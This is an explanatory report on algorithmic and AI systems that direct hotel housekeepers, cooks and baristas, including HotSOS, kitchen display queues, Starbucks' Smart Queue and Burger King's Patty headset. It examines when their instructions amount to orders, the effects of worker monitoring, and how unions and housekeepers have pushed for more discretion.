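# AI systems that direct hotel and restaurant staff: reliability, safety and human oversight

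## How software directs staff in hotels, restaurants and cafés

Hotels, restaurants and cafés use software to tell employees which room to clean or order to cook next, and how to make a drink they have not made before. Most employees who get these instructions work in frontline service, the jobs that provide guests with what they came for. *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a review that drew on 320 papers, includes food servers, front desk agents, bell attendants, housekeepers and line cooks among frontline workers.

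A staff-directing system is software that instructs employees during a shift on what to do next, in what order or how. It is one part of algorithmic management, the use of software for tasks a manager would otherwise do, such as assigning, timing and evaluating work. The term also covers programs that staff may never see, such as those that sift job applications or estimate who is about to resign. Algorithmic management does not have to involve what people now call AI. Rolf notes in *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* that for at least two decades employers have used simple algorithms (rules that people write in advance) to assign tasks and enforce deadlines.

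This report covers four kinds of system that direct staff. Housekeeping apps send hotel room attendants from one room to the next. Kitchen sequencing software queues incoming orders and shows cooks or baristas what to make first; Pizza Hut's kitchen and delivery software is similar. Voice assistants, such as Burger King's, talk to restaurant staff through headsets. AI agents take over parts of the manager's job, as one has done at a café in Stockholm. Housekeeping apps and kitchen queues work mainly by scoring each task and putting the highest-scoring one first. Headset assistants and AI managers use language models to write their instructions.

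### One instruction from start to finish

A housekeeping instruction usually begins at the front desk. When a guest checks out, the hotel's main software for reservations, rooms and bills lists the room as empty and dirty. Another guest may then phone to ask for an early check-in. Infor's *Setting an arriving guests room to priority clean* describes how a clerk can respond with one message that emails housekeeping and marks the room as a "priority clean" on the housekeeping assignment report. The room keeps that mark until someone updates its status to clean or closes the message by hand.

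Other products use an algorithm instead of a clerk. HotSOS Housekeeping, an app from the travel technology company Amadeus, ranks rooms using checkouts, requests for early check-in and guests' VIP status, and updates the ranking as these change, according to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*.

The attendant then receives the ranking as instructions on a phone or tablet. Oracle's *Task Companion (Housekeeping)*, a manual page for the company's OPERA hotel software, describes the steps. The attendant opens a task sheet, which lists the rooms in order of "auto-priority", and taps Start to see the first room. The attendant can begin the room, skip it, mark it "do not disturb", ask for help, view the whole list or take a break. Once the attendant begins, the screen shows the guest's preferred service time, any special instructions and, if the hotel has turned it on, a clock that counts up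 or down. After cleaning, the attendant sets the room's new status and taps "Finish this room", and the next room appears.

Oracle's product records attendants' taps, so a manager can compare the work each attendant has completed with the work on their list and see the average time spent on a room. The software also logs the creation and deletion of task sheets, but it purges this log after 30 days, according to Oracle's *Task Sheets*.

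A housekeeping app may record a room as finished some time after the attendant has left it, because the recorded time is when the attendant taps to mark the room complete. For *Working Together* (2025), Spektor, Fox and colleagues spent three days in May 2023 at a unionised hotel on the US West Coast and interviewed 60 people there about a housekeeping app that the hotel had used for about 15 years. The paper calls the hotel "Hotel WCM" and the app "UpKeep", both pseudonyms. When the researchers asked room attendants whether they sometimes cleaned several rooms and marked them all complete afterwards, the attendants laughed and said yes. Their supervisors reprimand them for it, because front desk staff use the record to tell waiting guests when a room is ready.

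Guest requests follow the same process, but with a shorter time limit. At Hotel WCM, a timer starts when a request, such as one for extra towels, is assigned to a worker. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, the app alerts a dispatcher or housekeeping manager, and then more senior staff.

### Kitchens and coffee bars

Restaurant orders move through a similar sequence in minutes or seconds. Christl (2023), in *Monitoring Work and Automating Task Allocation in Retail and Hospitality*, examined Oracle's manuals for kitchen display systems, the screens that replace printed order slips. The restaurant first sets a target preparation time for each dish or component of a dish. When an order comes in from a waiter or the web, the software splits it among the kitchen's stations (grill, salads, desserts and so on) according to how much each can handle. It can hold an item back so that it appears on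 the screen a minute later, or move up dishes that take a long time, VIP orders or orders with a large bill.

The cook sees the item with a running clock beside it and, when it is ready, confirms on the screen or on a row of buttons called a bump bar. If the item runs over its target time, the order turns yellow, and past a further limit it blinks red. Managers can later see how many alerts each kitchen had. Christl studied manuals and marketing material rather than working kitchens, so his account shows what the software can do, but a restaurant may have switched off much of it, including the timers. McDonald's was already using parts of this method in 1998, when it began sending orders to kitchen monitors as individual tasks. Its internal manuals allow 11 seconds to toast a bun, 20 to assemble the burger and 14 to wrap it.

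Starbucks calls its own sequencing software Smart Queue. Orders reach the bar from the counter, the drive-through, the mobile app and delivery services. Before the software arrived, this mix created what Fortune (2025) described as operational "chaos". Starbucks presents Smart Queue as a way to keep production "in rhythm" across all four. Simpler drinks might now be made ahead of earlier orders, according to Marketplace's *Why Starbucks is letting an algorithm decide the order drinks get made* (2025).

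Quartz (2026) pointed out that mobile customers wait longer when Starbucks puts in-store orders first, and that a surge in mobile orders makes things harder for walk-in customers and the baristas who serve them. Quartz argued that better sequencing of orders can ease this conflict, but that only having enough workers on the floor can resolve it.

### The settings of a housekeeping app

Attendants at two hotels with the same housekeeping app can have quite different working days, because each hotel sets how closely the app directs them.

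One setting determines whether dispatch, the assignment of a particular task to a particular worker, is automatic (software does it alone) or manual (a person decides). At Hotel WCM, the app and a dispatcher together produced each attendant's morning list of 14 rooms, but the dispatcher and supervisors assigned the tasks that came up during the day. Spektor and colleagues report that in most hotels the software assigns these tasks by itself. They watched the dispatcher, whom they call Dana, replace "do not disturb" rooms from a list of 33 unassigned ones while attendants kept phoning in. She recognized all 38 attendants on shift by voice, knew their seniority and their sections of the building, and tracked each one's workload in her head. Luz Nuñez, a housekeeper at a resort near Palm Springs that uses HotSOS, told Proof News that when she logs a "do not disturb" sign, the app adds another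 room to her queue.

Manual dispatch also had problems. Dana worked across several programs on one monitor, attendants complained that the process was slow, and some felt she was ignoring their requests. Manual dispatch also depends heavily on one person's memory, and a newer dispatcher might do the job much worse.

A hotel can also choose how much of the day's work an attendant sees. UpKeep can show the full list or only one room at a time. Amadeus (2025) announced in April that hotels could configure the list view in HotSOS separately for each attendant. An attendant who sees only one room at a time cannot plan a route, regardless of the rules on cleaning order.

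A separate setting determines whether attendants must take rooms as they come or may choose the order themselves, which is called self-sequencing. UpKeep had no switch for self-sequencing, but Hotel WCM allowed it indirectly by giving every room the same number of priority points, which the app uses to rank rooms. Attendants could then press "come back later" until the app offered the room they wanted. Any attendant on the same app could press that button, but a union contract gave those at Hotel WCM the right to use it in this way. In other hotels the points differ, and staff notice the highest-priority rooms most. HotSOS shows a "room rush" in red so that users can spot it without reviewing the points, according to Amadeus' *REX versus HotSOS Housekeeping* (2024).

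Priority points determine when a room comes up, while workload credits determine how many rooms go on one person's list. A credit is a unit of cleaning effort whose size varies by hotel. At Hotel WCM, an attendant might have 14 credits a day, with an ordinary room worth about one and a checkout, a trashed room or a large suite worth more. Nuñez has to earn 420 credits a day at her resort, where a credit is roughly a minute. The two quotas require the same amount of work if an ordinary room takes half an hour.

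According to Amadeus' *Attendant console overview*, HotSOS needs a default daily goal for each attendant before functions such as automatic assignment can work. In its example, management raises a newcomer's goal as she gets more practice. A supervisor can change an attendant's goal for a single day but has to enter a reason.

Oracle's *Configuring Scheduled Task Credit Rules* gives an example of how credits are used to divide rooms between task sheets. One sheet lists 14 rooms whose guests are leaving, at 20 credits each, for a total of 280. The hotel has also set three rules that add credits on heavy days: 5 for more than 8 departures, 10 for more than 10 and 15 for more than 12. All three apply, which brings the total to 310. If the hotel allows at most 300 credits on a sheet, the software moves the last room to the next sheet, leaving the attendant with 13 rooms and 290 credits. Other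 rules can add credits for a team meeting, a rollaway bed or rooms on more than one floor. Hotel staff enter every figure in this calculation, so the rules divide rooms "evenly and fairly", as Oracle promises, only to the extent that those figures match the work.

### Six rooms on two floors

An invented example shows what the choice between fixed and free order involves. An attendant has six rooms to clean, 301, 302 and 303 on the third floor and 401, 402 and 403 on the fourth, and starts with the cart on the fourth floor. A VIP is due in 402, and a guest has asked for early check-in to 301. Guests have checked out of 403 and 303, and new guests arrive in both rooms in the afternoon. The guests in 401 and 302 are staying another night. The app ranks the rooms by guest priority in the order 402, 301, 403, 303, 401, 302. Each room takes 30 minutes, and each change of floor takes 5 minutes,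 including moving the cart and waiting for the lift.

| Order of cleaning | Rooms in sequence | Floor changes | Room 301 ready after | All six ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest priority | 402, 301, 403, 303, 401, 302 | 5 | 65 minutes | 205 minutes |
| Attendant's own order | 402, 403, 401, 301, 303, 302 | 1 | 125 minutes | 185 minutes |
| Compromise | 402, 301, 303, 302, 403, 401 | 2 | 65 minutes | 190 minutes |

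The attendant's own order, which finishes one floor before starting the other, saves four trips and 20 minutes compared with the ranking, but the guest for 301 waits an hour longer. Under the ranking, the attendant changes floor after every room, and most of those trips do not help either urgent guest. The compromise order gets both urgent rooms ready as early as the ranking does and takes only one more trip than the attendant's own order. An attendant who can see the whole list and the reasons for the ranking could quickly find that order, but one who sees only one room at a time could not.

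Housekeepers in real hotels make trips like those in the first row of the table, but longer. Elsa Roldan, a housekeeper on the Las Vegas Strip, told Proof News that HotSOS had sent her back and forth across several floors to reach checked-out rooms, and that she sometimes spent 20 minutes travelling. The software may have been working as intended. Spektor and colleagues observe that UpKeep is designed to get particular rooms ready as quickly as possible, and may put a VIP's room first wherever it is, because hotels earn much of their profit from returning guests. Warehouse systems, by contrast, are typically designed to keep labour costs down. The first row of the table is a success if the measure is how quickly rooms 402 and 301 become available.

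Hotels can limit the walking without giving up the ranking. In a competing product from Unifocus, they can cap the number of floors on an attendant's list, as *Creating task sheets* explains. Oracle's software can instead compensate for the walking by adding a travelling credit for each floor change when it distributes the rooms, according to Oracle's *Generating Task Sheets*. With a travelling credit of 5, the attendant in the example would get 25 extra credits for the first row and 5 for the second. But the software calculates these credits before cleaning starts, so it leaves out any trips that an early arrival, such as a VIP at eleven o'clock, could add.

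### Systems that use language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next words, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as email, a staff rota or a supplier's order form, that takes a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents.

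Starbucks baristas use their store's iPads to ask questions of Green Dot Assist, which replies conversationally, CX Dive reported. The tool runs on Microsoft Azure's OpenAI platform. It can check a drink's ingredients, teach new employees the recipes, help fix a machine and help managers who need cover after a last-minute absence. Fortune (2026) adds that it suggests ingredient substitutions.

Green Dot Assist takes a question in ordinary language, draws on whatever recipes and manuals the company has connected, and responds with a few sentences rather than a position in a queue. The barista need not report back after making the drink, so the tool may have no record of whether anyone followed the answer. It responds only when asked, whereas a housekeeping app displays the next room automatically. A voice assistant in a headset can work either way.

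When an agent does the manager's job, its context window affects the instructions staff receive. For example, if a supplier writes on Monday that Thursday's bread will be late, the agent can account for this in Thursday's instructions only if the message is still in the window, or if the agent has saved it somewhere and looks it up.

### How widely employers use these systems

Nobody has a reliable count of how many workers are directed by software. Rolf gives several reasons: workers often do not know that such software is in use, managers may not know either when it comes as an add-on to a larger program, and some firms exaggerate their use while others play it down. He cites a large European survey in which 14.1% of employees worked under some degree of algorithmic management, and a 2022 White House report that put the share at around 20% in American retail, transport and finance. Neither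 figure is specific to hotels or restaurants, and both are several years old.

Spektor and colleagues wrote in their 2023 review that hotels already used algorithmic management widely, and that the pandemic had pushed it further into housekeeping as hotels moved from daily cleaning to cleaning on request. Their definition of algorithmic management is broad, however, and includes software that forecasts demand or tracks linen without instructing anyone.

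The larger adoption figures come from vendors. Oracle told customers in 2023 that 40,000 hotels with 4.8 million rooms, and 350,000 restaurants, had its software, according to Christl. Those totals include places that use it only to take bookings or payments. Amadeus claimed in a 2021 promotional video, cited by Proof News, that more than 70% of global hotel brands relied on its HotSOS products, which include the housekeeping app. It also advertises that Marriott has approved the app for its hotels, but that does not show how many have installed it. Amadeus also claims a double-digit rise in housekeepers' productivity and savings of $166 per room per year. Price is unlikely to stop small businesses from using such software, since Christl found a kitchen display system on sale in 2023 from $20 a month.

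In the summer of 2025, Starbucks chief executive Brian Niccol planned to have Smart Queue running in all of the company's roughly 11,000 US locations by September, according to Global Coffee Report. In May 2026, Fortune listed Smart Queue and Green Dot Assist among the company's current tools. *Starbucks explores AI tools to help baristas as it pushes for growth* (Sunil, 2026) reported that by the end of October 2026 the chain was testing further AI tools to help baristas take orders and personalise their service.

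## Orders, advice and the freedom to refuse

When a housekeeping app puts room 301 at the top of an attendant's list, she may have to go there next, or she may be free to finish her corridor first. The screen can look the same in both cases. Whether the app has given her an order depends on what would happen to her if she ignored it.

An order, in this sense, is an instruction that the employer makes costly to ignore. Advice recommends something but leaves the worker free to do otherwise without getting into trouble. Information only describes the situation, as a list of the ingredients in a drink does. Three questions help to tell an order from advice or information:

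1. Does the software lock the sequence of tasks, so that the worker has to deal with the one on the screen before she can start another?
2. Does it record when she does something else?
3. Can a manager use that record to question or discipline her?

A lock can make an instruction an order without a manager's help. A record does so only if somebody might act on it.

The worker must also be worse off specifically because she ignored the software. Suppose a cook asks a headset for a recipe, ignores the answer and makes a bad burger. Her manager may complain, but he would complain just as much if the recipe had been on a poster, so the headset only gave her information. The relevant comparison is between a worker who ignores the software's instruction and one who does the same thing without having been given an instruction.

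Workers can treat an instruction as an order even when punishment for ignoring it is unlikely. In an invented example, an attendant can save 5 minutes of walking by skipping a distant room that the app has put next. Each skip carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing her job, which would cost her eight weeks' pay. At 40 hours a week, eight weeks is 19,200 minutes, so each skip costs her about 19 minutes' pay on average, more than the 5 minutes she saves. Attendants at her hotel could therefore follow the list exactly even if managers punished almost nobody.

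The risk depends partly on how easily an employer can dismiss people. Most workers in New York City are employed at will, so an employer can fire them without giving a reason, unless this breaks laws against discrimination or retaliation. The New York City Comptroller's *Open for Business* (2025) explains that fast food is an exception, because a city law requires fast-food employers to have just cause. The same prompt in a headset could therefore be closer to advice for a fast-food worker in the city than for a cook in a full-service restaurant.

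Housekeeping apps often meet all three conditions. In *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) describe what 75 unionised room attendants, all women, said about UpKeep in workshops, interviews and design sessions between 2020 and 2022. Before the app, attendants got a paper list and cleaned the rooms in whatever order they liked. Most of the versions they now used did not let them reorder the list, but some attendants departed from it anyway. Liza (a pseudonym) said that when the software assigned her a distant room and she had another she could clean, she cleaned the other one first.

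Most attendants could not openly complain about extra work, because a manager might treat the complaint as insubordination and discipline or even dismiss them. Luz Nuñez told Proof News that managers at the Palm Springs-area resort where she works may question attendants who regularly miss their daily quota of credits.

The record can also count against someone who did as she was told. Olivia, another attendant in the study, said front desk staff sometimes forget to enter a guest's request until an hour later. The app then shows that she has had the request for an hour when she has only just received it, and she gets in trouble for the delay.

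A worker may be happy to follow an instruction that counts as an order by the test above. A housekeeper named Flores, who also works at a resort near Palm Springs, told Proof News that she rushes to a room if the app directs her there. She likes having her assignments in one place and being able to request a bedsheet by phone.

### Burger King's headset assistant

Patty, the voice assistant in Burger King's headsets, is harder to classify because it does several jobs. Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, said in February 2026 that it was testing Patty in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Employees can ask Patty how to make an item, or tell it to take something off the digital menus when the ingredients run out. Patty alerts the manager if the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer scans a QR code to report a messy bathroom.

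Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, can guide employees step by step through cleaning a milkshake machine, according to The Jerusalem Post, and it draws on data from kitchen equipment, stock records, staff schedules and digital orders. RED FM's *Burger King to roll out AI assistant "Patty"* (2026) adds that it can suggest ways to get customers to buy more than they came for.

Patty's listening attracted the most attention. NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* (2026) reports that Patty starts listening when a customer pulls up to order and stops when the car drives away. The system picks out phrases such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" in the employee's speech. These can feed into a "friendliness" assessment of the whole restaurant, which managers see.

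| What Patty does | Can employees do otherwise? | Would a manager find out? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about a recipe or cleaning | Yes, though the food or the machine may suffer | Unclear | Information |
| Reports low stock or a dirty bathroom to the manager | The manager decides what to do | The manager already knows | Information, until the manager sends someone |
| Suggests an upsell | Yes | Unclear | Advice, or an order if managers check |
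| Listens for polite phrases | Yes | Yes, at least from the restaurant's figure | Depends on what managers do with the figure |

Burger King planned to offer BK Assistant, the wider platform that includes Patty, to all its US restaurants by the end of 2026, and to introduce Patty at many of its 380 Canadian restaurants around the same time. The Jerusalem Post put the target at 7,000 locations in North America. BK Assistant also comes as a website and an app, so a restaurant offered the platform may not be using the headsets. In late November, QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) listed Burger King, Domino's and Papa Johns among the chains using or testing technology that can track employees. Burger King had still not published a count of restaurants using Patty beyond the 500 in the pilot.

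### The claim that Patty is a coaching tool

Burger King says that Patty's listening is for coaching. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company told Durbin. Its case can be set out as an argument with four premises, of which the company states the first three and needs the fourth:

1. Patty measures how a restaurant is doing and does not score individual employees.
2. The polite phrases are one signal among many.
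3. Managers use the results to recognise and coach their teams.
4. If nobody uses a measurement against an employee, it costs her nothing to ignore it.

It would follow that an employee who never says "please" has ignored some advice and disobeyed nobody.

When a crew is small, a figure for the restaurant can amount to a figure for one person. If the same employee takes every drive-through order on weekday evenings, the friendliness figure for those evenings is a figure for her, even without her name on it. This matters because Burger King wants the analysis to show managers how hospitality varies between shifts, and the platform already has the staff schedules. The company could respond with a technical limit, such as never showing a figure based on fewer than five employees or less than a week of orders. That would be a better reply than saying that a manager in a small restaurant hears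 who says "please" anyway, since no manager hears every order. It would also make the first premise much easier to believe.

Other companies do score individuals. Chang describes Riley, a system used at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen, which collects audio and video and tracks how often employees offer a larger size or mention the loyalty programme. One of Riley's own case studies, on Dairy Queen, advertises individual performance scores. QSR Web reports that such scores can influence scheduling and discipline in some fast-food systems, but does not say that Burger King's is one of them. Patty, as Burger King describes it, is considerably milder than Riley.

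Having many signals may not help employees much if they know only a few of them. Someone who has heard that the headset detects "welcome", "please" and "thank you" can protect herself by saying all three to every customer, but then she is following a script, whether or not the company intended one. Burger King's digital chief, Thibault Roux, told NBC News that picking keywords was "one mechanism" for working out how to define friendliness. The company is also training the system to capture tone of voice, which could make the measure less crude. But an employee cannot check her tone against a list, and the EU bans most uses of AI to infer emotions at work.

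The third premise is about how managers will behave, which Burger King can't guarantee by stating its intentions. A franchise owner with too few hours to go around might give fewer to the crew with the lowest figure. Where employment is at will, the owner would not have to explain the decision. A company's stated purpose still helps, because it shapes training and employees can quote it to a manager. A written rule against using the figure in decisions about pay, hours or discipline would help more.

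The fourth premise is the most plausible, but coaching can be an order. A manager who tells an employee that friendliness is down and that she should say "thank you" more often is using his authority over her, however kindly he puts it. Managers gave such talks long before headsets could monitor speech, but Patty adds a record of every customer order, which makes the next talk harder to avoid.

Monitoring of this kind may also fail to improve anyone's work. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports on a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by the management researcher Daniel Ravid. The analysis covered more than 23,000 people, including call centre workers, office staff and police on patrol, and found no correlation between how much employers monitored workers and how well those workers performed. Monitoring tended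 to raise stress. Workers who understood how the monitoring worked and what the data was for felt more fairly treated than those who got little explanation.

One study in the same article is more favourable to monitoring. When top-performing freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, were given the option to switch monitoring off but were not told why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall when they were told that they had earned the option through good work. The effect of a tool like Patty may therefore depend a great deal on how managers present it.

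On the evidence so far, Patty's answers about recipes and cleaning are information, and the company describes them fairly. The friendliness figure could be advice, but only if Burger King keeps it from identifying individual workers and stops managers from using it against them. The company has promised in general terms not to identify individuals, but has not committed to restricting how managers use the figure.

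### What counting "please" measures

Even a perfect count of "please" would measure only how often employees say the word. To use the count as a measure of friendliness, a microphone has to pick up the employee's voice over the traffic, software has to turn the sound into text and find the phrases, and someone has to interpret the total. An error can enter at each step, and the last is the least technical. A tired employee can get credit for saying "thank you" in an unfriendly voice, while another who says "You're all set, drive safe, love" may get none.

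In the company's favour, Roux said it had gathered input from franchise owners and customers on how to measure friendliness, according to Verdict Foodservice. Polite phrases are also easy to count, and a restaurant where staff never say "welcome" probably has a problem.

But customers also want accurate orders and better service. In July 2026 Burger King introduced a "Whopper Guarantee", which promises a free burger if the order is wrong, and a manager role called the "Your Way Champion". Mull (2026), in *Burger King makes major changes after thousands of customers sounded off*, reports that these changes followed thousands of calls demanding better order accuracy and service. An employee who skips "please" in order to read the order back might serve those customers better but lower her restaurant's count. Patty also analyses drive-through audio for order accuracy, so Burger King could weigh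 accuracy against politeness.

Speech recognition adds a different kind of error because it works better for some people than for others. Koenecke and colleagues, in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribed native English accents more accurately than non-native ones, and American accents more accurately than British or Australian ones.

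Neither study tested Patty, and the 2020 figures come from systems that their makers have since replaced. Short, common phrases such as "thank you" should be easier to recognise than free conversation, although engine noise and a cheap microphone would make them harder to pick up. Even so, uneven accuracy can have a large effect on scores. Suppose that two employees each say "thank you" in 90 of 100 orders, and that the software catches the phrase 95% of the time for one and 80% for the other. It would count about 86 for the first and 72 for the second, so a manager would see a gap of 14 orders even though both said it equally often.

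Averaging over a restaurant does not remove this error if accents differ between restaurants. A branch that employs many recent immigrants could get a lower friendliness figure than one across town even if its staff were just as friendly. Burger King could test for this by having people listen to a sample of orders and comparing their counts with the software's for each accent.

### Why people do what software tells them

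Compliance means doing what an instruction says, for whatever reason. A worker may comply because they are afraid to refuse or because they trust the instruction. Discretion is the freedom an employer gives a worker to decide whether, when or how to carry out an instruction. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Compliance under pressure and automation bias can easily occur separately. An attendant who walks to a distant room because she fears her manager's questions may be quite sure that the app is wrong, in which case she shows no automation bias. A barista who puts the wrong syrup in a drink because a tablet listed it does show automation bias, even though nobody would have punished her for checking. Training staff to be more sceptical might help the barista, but it wouldn't help the attendant, who is already sceptical and needs more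 discretion.

Research on office work hints at how common unchecked acceptance may be. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, that generative AI mainly helps inexperienced and weaker workers in experiments on simple tasks. They warn that some of the gain may come from "passive pasting", when people hand in what the AI wrote without changing it. This need not be automation bias, since someone may paste an answer because she does not care whether it is right.

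People seem more willing to refuse software than a human supervisor when told to do something wrong. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2024), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Some participants received unethical instructions from a human supervisor and others from an AI, and those instructed by the AI consistently complied less, partly because they saw less of a mind in it. The result held in the last experiment, where money was at stake. Reactions also varied with age and with people's general tendency to comply without dissent.

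The study is weak evidence that hotel staff would refuse a bad instruction from an app, because its participants could disobey without risking a job. The instructions were also openly unethical, whereas sending a housekeeper to the wrong floor is only unhelpful. And a room attendant may see the order as coming from her supervisor rather than the app, if she knows that the supervisor set it up and will read the record.

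Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, found people more accepting of an AI manager. They built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and had 382 players try to make an iron pickaxe in three rounds of ten minutes. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The researchers assigned players at random to one of four kinds of manager:

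| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect on motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled human player | 29 cents | – |
| A human with an AI's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear change |
| An AI that followed rules about pace of progress | 18 cents | No clear change |
| An AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower |

Human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time, and each AI manager gave it 1% of the time. Players earned about 40% less under the rule-following AI than under a human, but did not rate their treatment as less fair overall. Players with human managers felt unfairly treated when they were rated lower than they had rated themselves. This reaction was weaker under the rule-following AI. The harsher AI, which cut pay by about 60%, lowered players' sense of fairness and their motivation. Dong and colleagues cannot tell whether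 this was because the cuts were deeper or because that AI judged people differently.

Although the experiment found no clear change in motivation under the rule-following AI, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop. The players were 70% male, were 26 years old on average and worked for about 40 minutes. The researchers did not let them talk to one another, whereas housekeepers can compare lists in the corridor. Kate, an attendant in *Designing for Wellbeing*, described asking her neighbours whether the app had added rooms to their lists too, and finding that it had given them five more.

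Participants resisted an AI in one set of experiments and put up with it in the other, but both results could come from the same belief, that an AI has no mind. An AI without a mind has little moral authority to make someone do wrong. It also cannot be mean, so a low rating from it may hurt less. If so, hotel and restaurant staff might readily refuse a shocking instruction from software but be slow to protest against a long run of slightly unfair ones. No experiment has yet tested this on people who clean rooms or cook for a living.

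### When overriding the software improves the result

Whether a worker should override the system's instruction, by replacing or ignoring it, depends on what information the worker has that the software lacks. The best field evidence comes from warehouses. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where software specified which items to pack in which box and in what order. The workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole these departures made packing slower.

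Some of the workers' deviations were improvements. Workers sometimes had information about the items that the algorithm lacked, and found a better way to pack them. In other cases the instructions were correct in theory but too awkward to carry out, so workers used a larger box.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and had the software adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and packing them took 4.5% less time. Refusals can thus show where instructions are impractical, provided that someone studies them before punishing the workers.

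Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021) describes a retail field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. An algorithm advised the workers who stocked the machines on which drinks to put in them. They followed the advice more readily when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. This suggests that people are more willing to take advice from software that uses their input, though it does not show that the workers' forecasts were good.

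Hotels resemble the warehouse in some ways. An attendant can see that a room is filthy, the linen cupboard is empty or the lift is slow, and the app may have no record of this. Overriding the app for such reasons will often save time. But she may also leave a distant room until last without knowing that a guest with a sick child is waiting for it in the lobby, and then it would have been better to follow the app.

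Full compliance has its own drawbacks when the software tracks only part of the job. A 2020 study, which Scientific American also describes, found that truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours, which the devices recorded, but more likely to crash.

### How Las Vegas housekeepers won back the order of their rooms

Elsa Roldan used to clean rooms at a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip in almost any order she chose, ticking them off on a clipboard. She lost that choice in 2019, when the hotel introduced the HotSOS software. That year her union, the Culinary Workers Union Local 226, raised the matter with the biggest employers on the Strip. The dispute lasted three years, according to Proof News.

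The union held about a dozen meetings with hotel management, where housekeepers described their days with the app. Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, said they showed management that attendants were crisscrossing the building and that the hotel was losing efficiency. He would not name the hotels, but the union's newsletters mention a multi-year fight with MGM Resorts over HotSOS.

In late 2022 major employers on the Strip agreed with the union to turn on an app feature that mostly keeps attendants near their stations instead of sending them across the hotel. Attendants may also clean their assigned rooms in the order they choose. Roldan said they can clean a vacant room they see even if it is not on their digital list. The union also got the app's GPS tracking switched off.

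The app still times how long Roldan takes to clean a room and travel to the next. "We don't like to be monitored," she said. By the test at the start of this section, the agreements removed the lock but kept much of the record. The list is now more like information about which rooms need cleaning, but the timing still gives her a reason to hurry.

Keeping attendants near their stations improves the assignments themselves, so it would help even a newcomer who followed the list exactly. Letting attendants choose their own order helps when something comes up that the software did not account for. A hotel could adopt either change without the other. It is hard to say how much each contributed in Las Vegas, because the account comes from union officials and housekeepers, and nobody has published figures on walking, cleaning times or guests' waits before and after. The hotels agreed to the changes,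 which is some evidence that they did not expect to lose much.

Since then, the Culinary Union has reached agreements over HotSOS with every Las Vegas casino resort where it has members, and hotel unions elsewhere have used the wording as a starting point in their own negotiations. Michelle Miller of Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy called the result a "patchwork of protection". Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and an attendant who doesn't would have to ask for the same freedom on her own.

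### What housekeepers would change

Attendants have also drawn up more detailed plans for a better app. Spektor and colleagues invited five women from their workshops, who all knew UpKeep well, to two one-hour design sessions each. The researchers turned the attendants' ideas from the first session into mock-up screens, which the attendants checked for problems in the second. All five wanted to set the order of their own room lists.

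They also wanted a way to explain why a room was not done. In one mock-up, the attendant marks that a room could not be completed and picks a reason, such as missing supplies. She taps pictures of what she needs, and the app sends a separate request to whoever can bring each item. At present, an attendant who can't finish a room may look slow. Maria, who works at a hotel that is always short of linen, said that managers tell her off for unfinished rooms even though she gives them long lists of what is missing. With the new screen, she could use the app's record to support her account in a dispute.

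Another mock-up lets an attendant set a status showing that she is busy with a job outside her list. Dulce said that guests who have declined service still call for towels and sheets, and that she cannot turn them away just because their room is not on her list. A status would make this work visible, and a hotel could reduce her other tasks to match. It would also add to what managers can monitor and what attendants have to type.

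The women suggested that supervisors attach a note to rooms added at short notice, giving the reason and thanking the attendant. Supervisors used to explain such changes by phone or in person. The attendants also proposed a digital bulletin board with news of large events, and an alert to all staff when something like bad weather brings a rush of guests.

In the first session, some participants went further and proposed that new rooms arrive as requests that an attendant could accept or reject. When they saw the mock-up in the second session, they concluded that they could not realistically press "reject" without fear of being fired. They also worried that rooms turned down by senior attendants might fall to junior ones. They kept the button only for cases such as assignments that would require overtime, where an attendant might have more of a choice.

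The women in these sessions were not typical, because union staff recruited them and most were already active in changing their workplaces. One of the paper's authors also works for the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE. Attendants who struggle with the app's basic functions might ask for something simpler. But if experienced union members did not feel safe pressing "reject", people with less protection are unlikely to feel safer.

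## Reliability: whether an instruction fits the situation

The reliability of a staff-directing system is how often its instructions fit the situation in which staff receive them. An instruction fits if a competent supervisor who could see the room or kitchen at that moment would have given it too. Measuring this is laborious because someone has to check in person. Test accuracy and uptime are easier to measure, and people easily mistake them for reliability.

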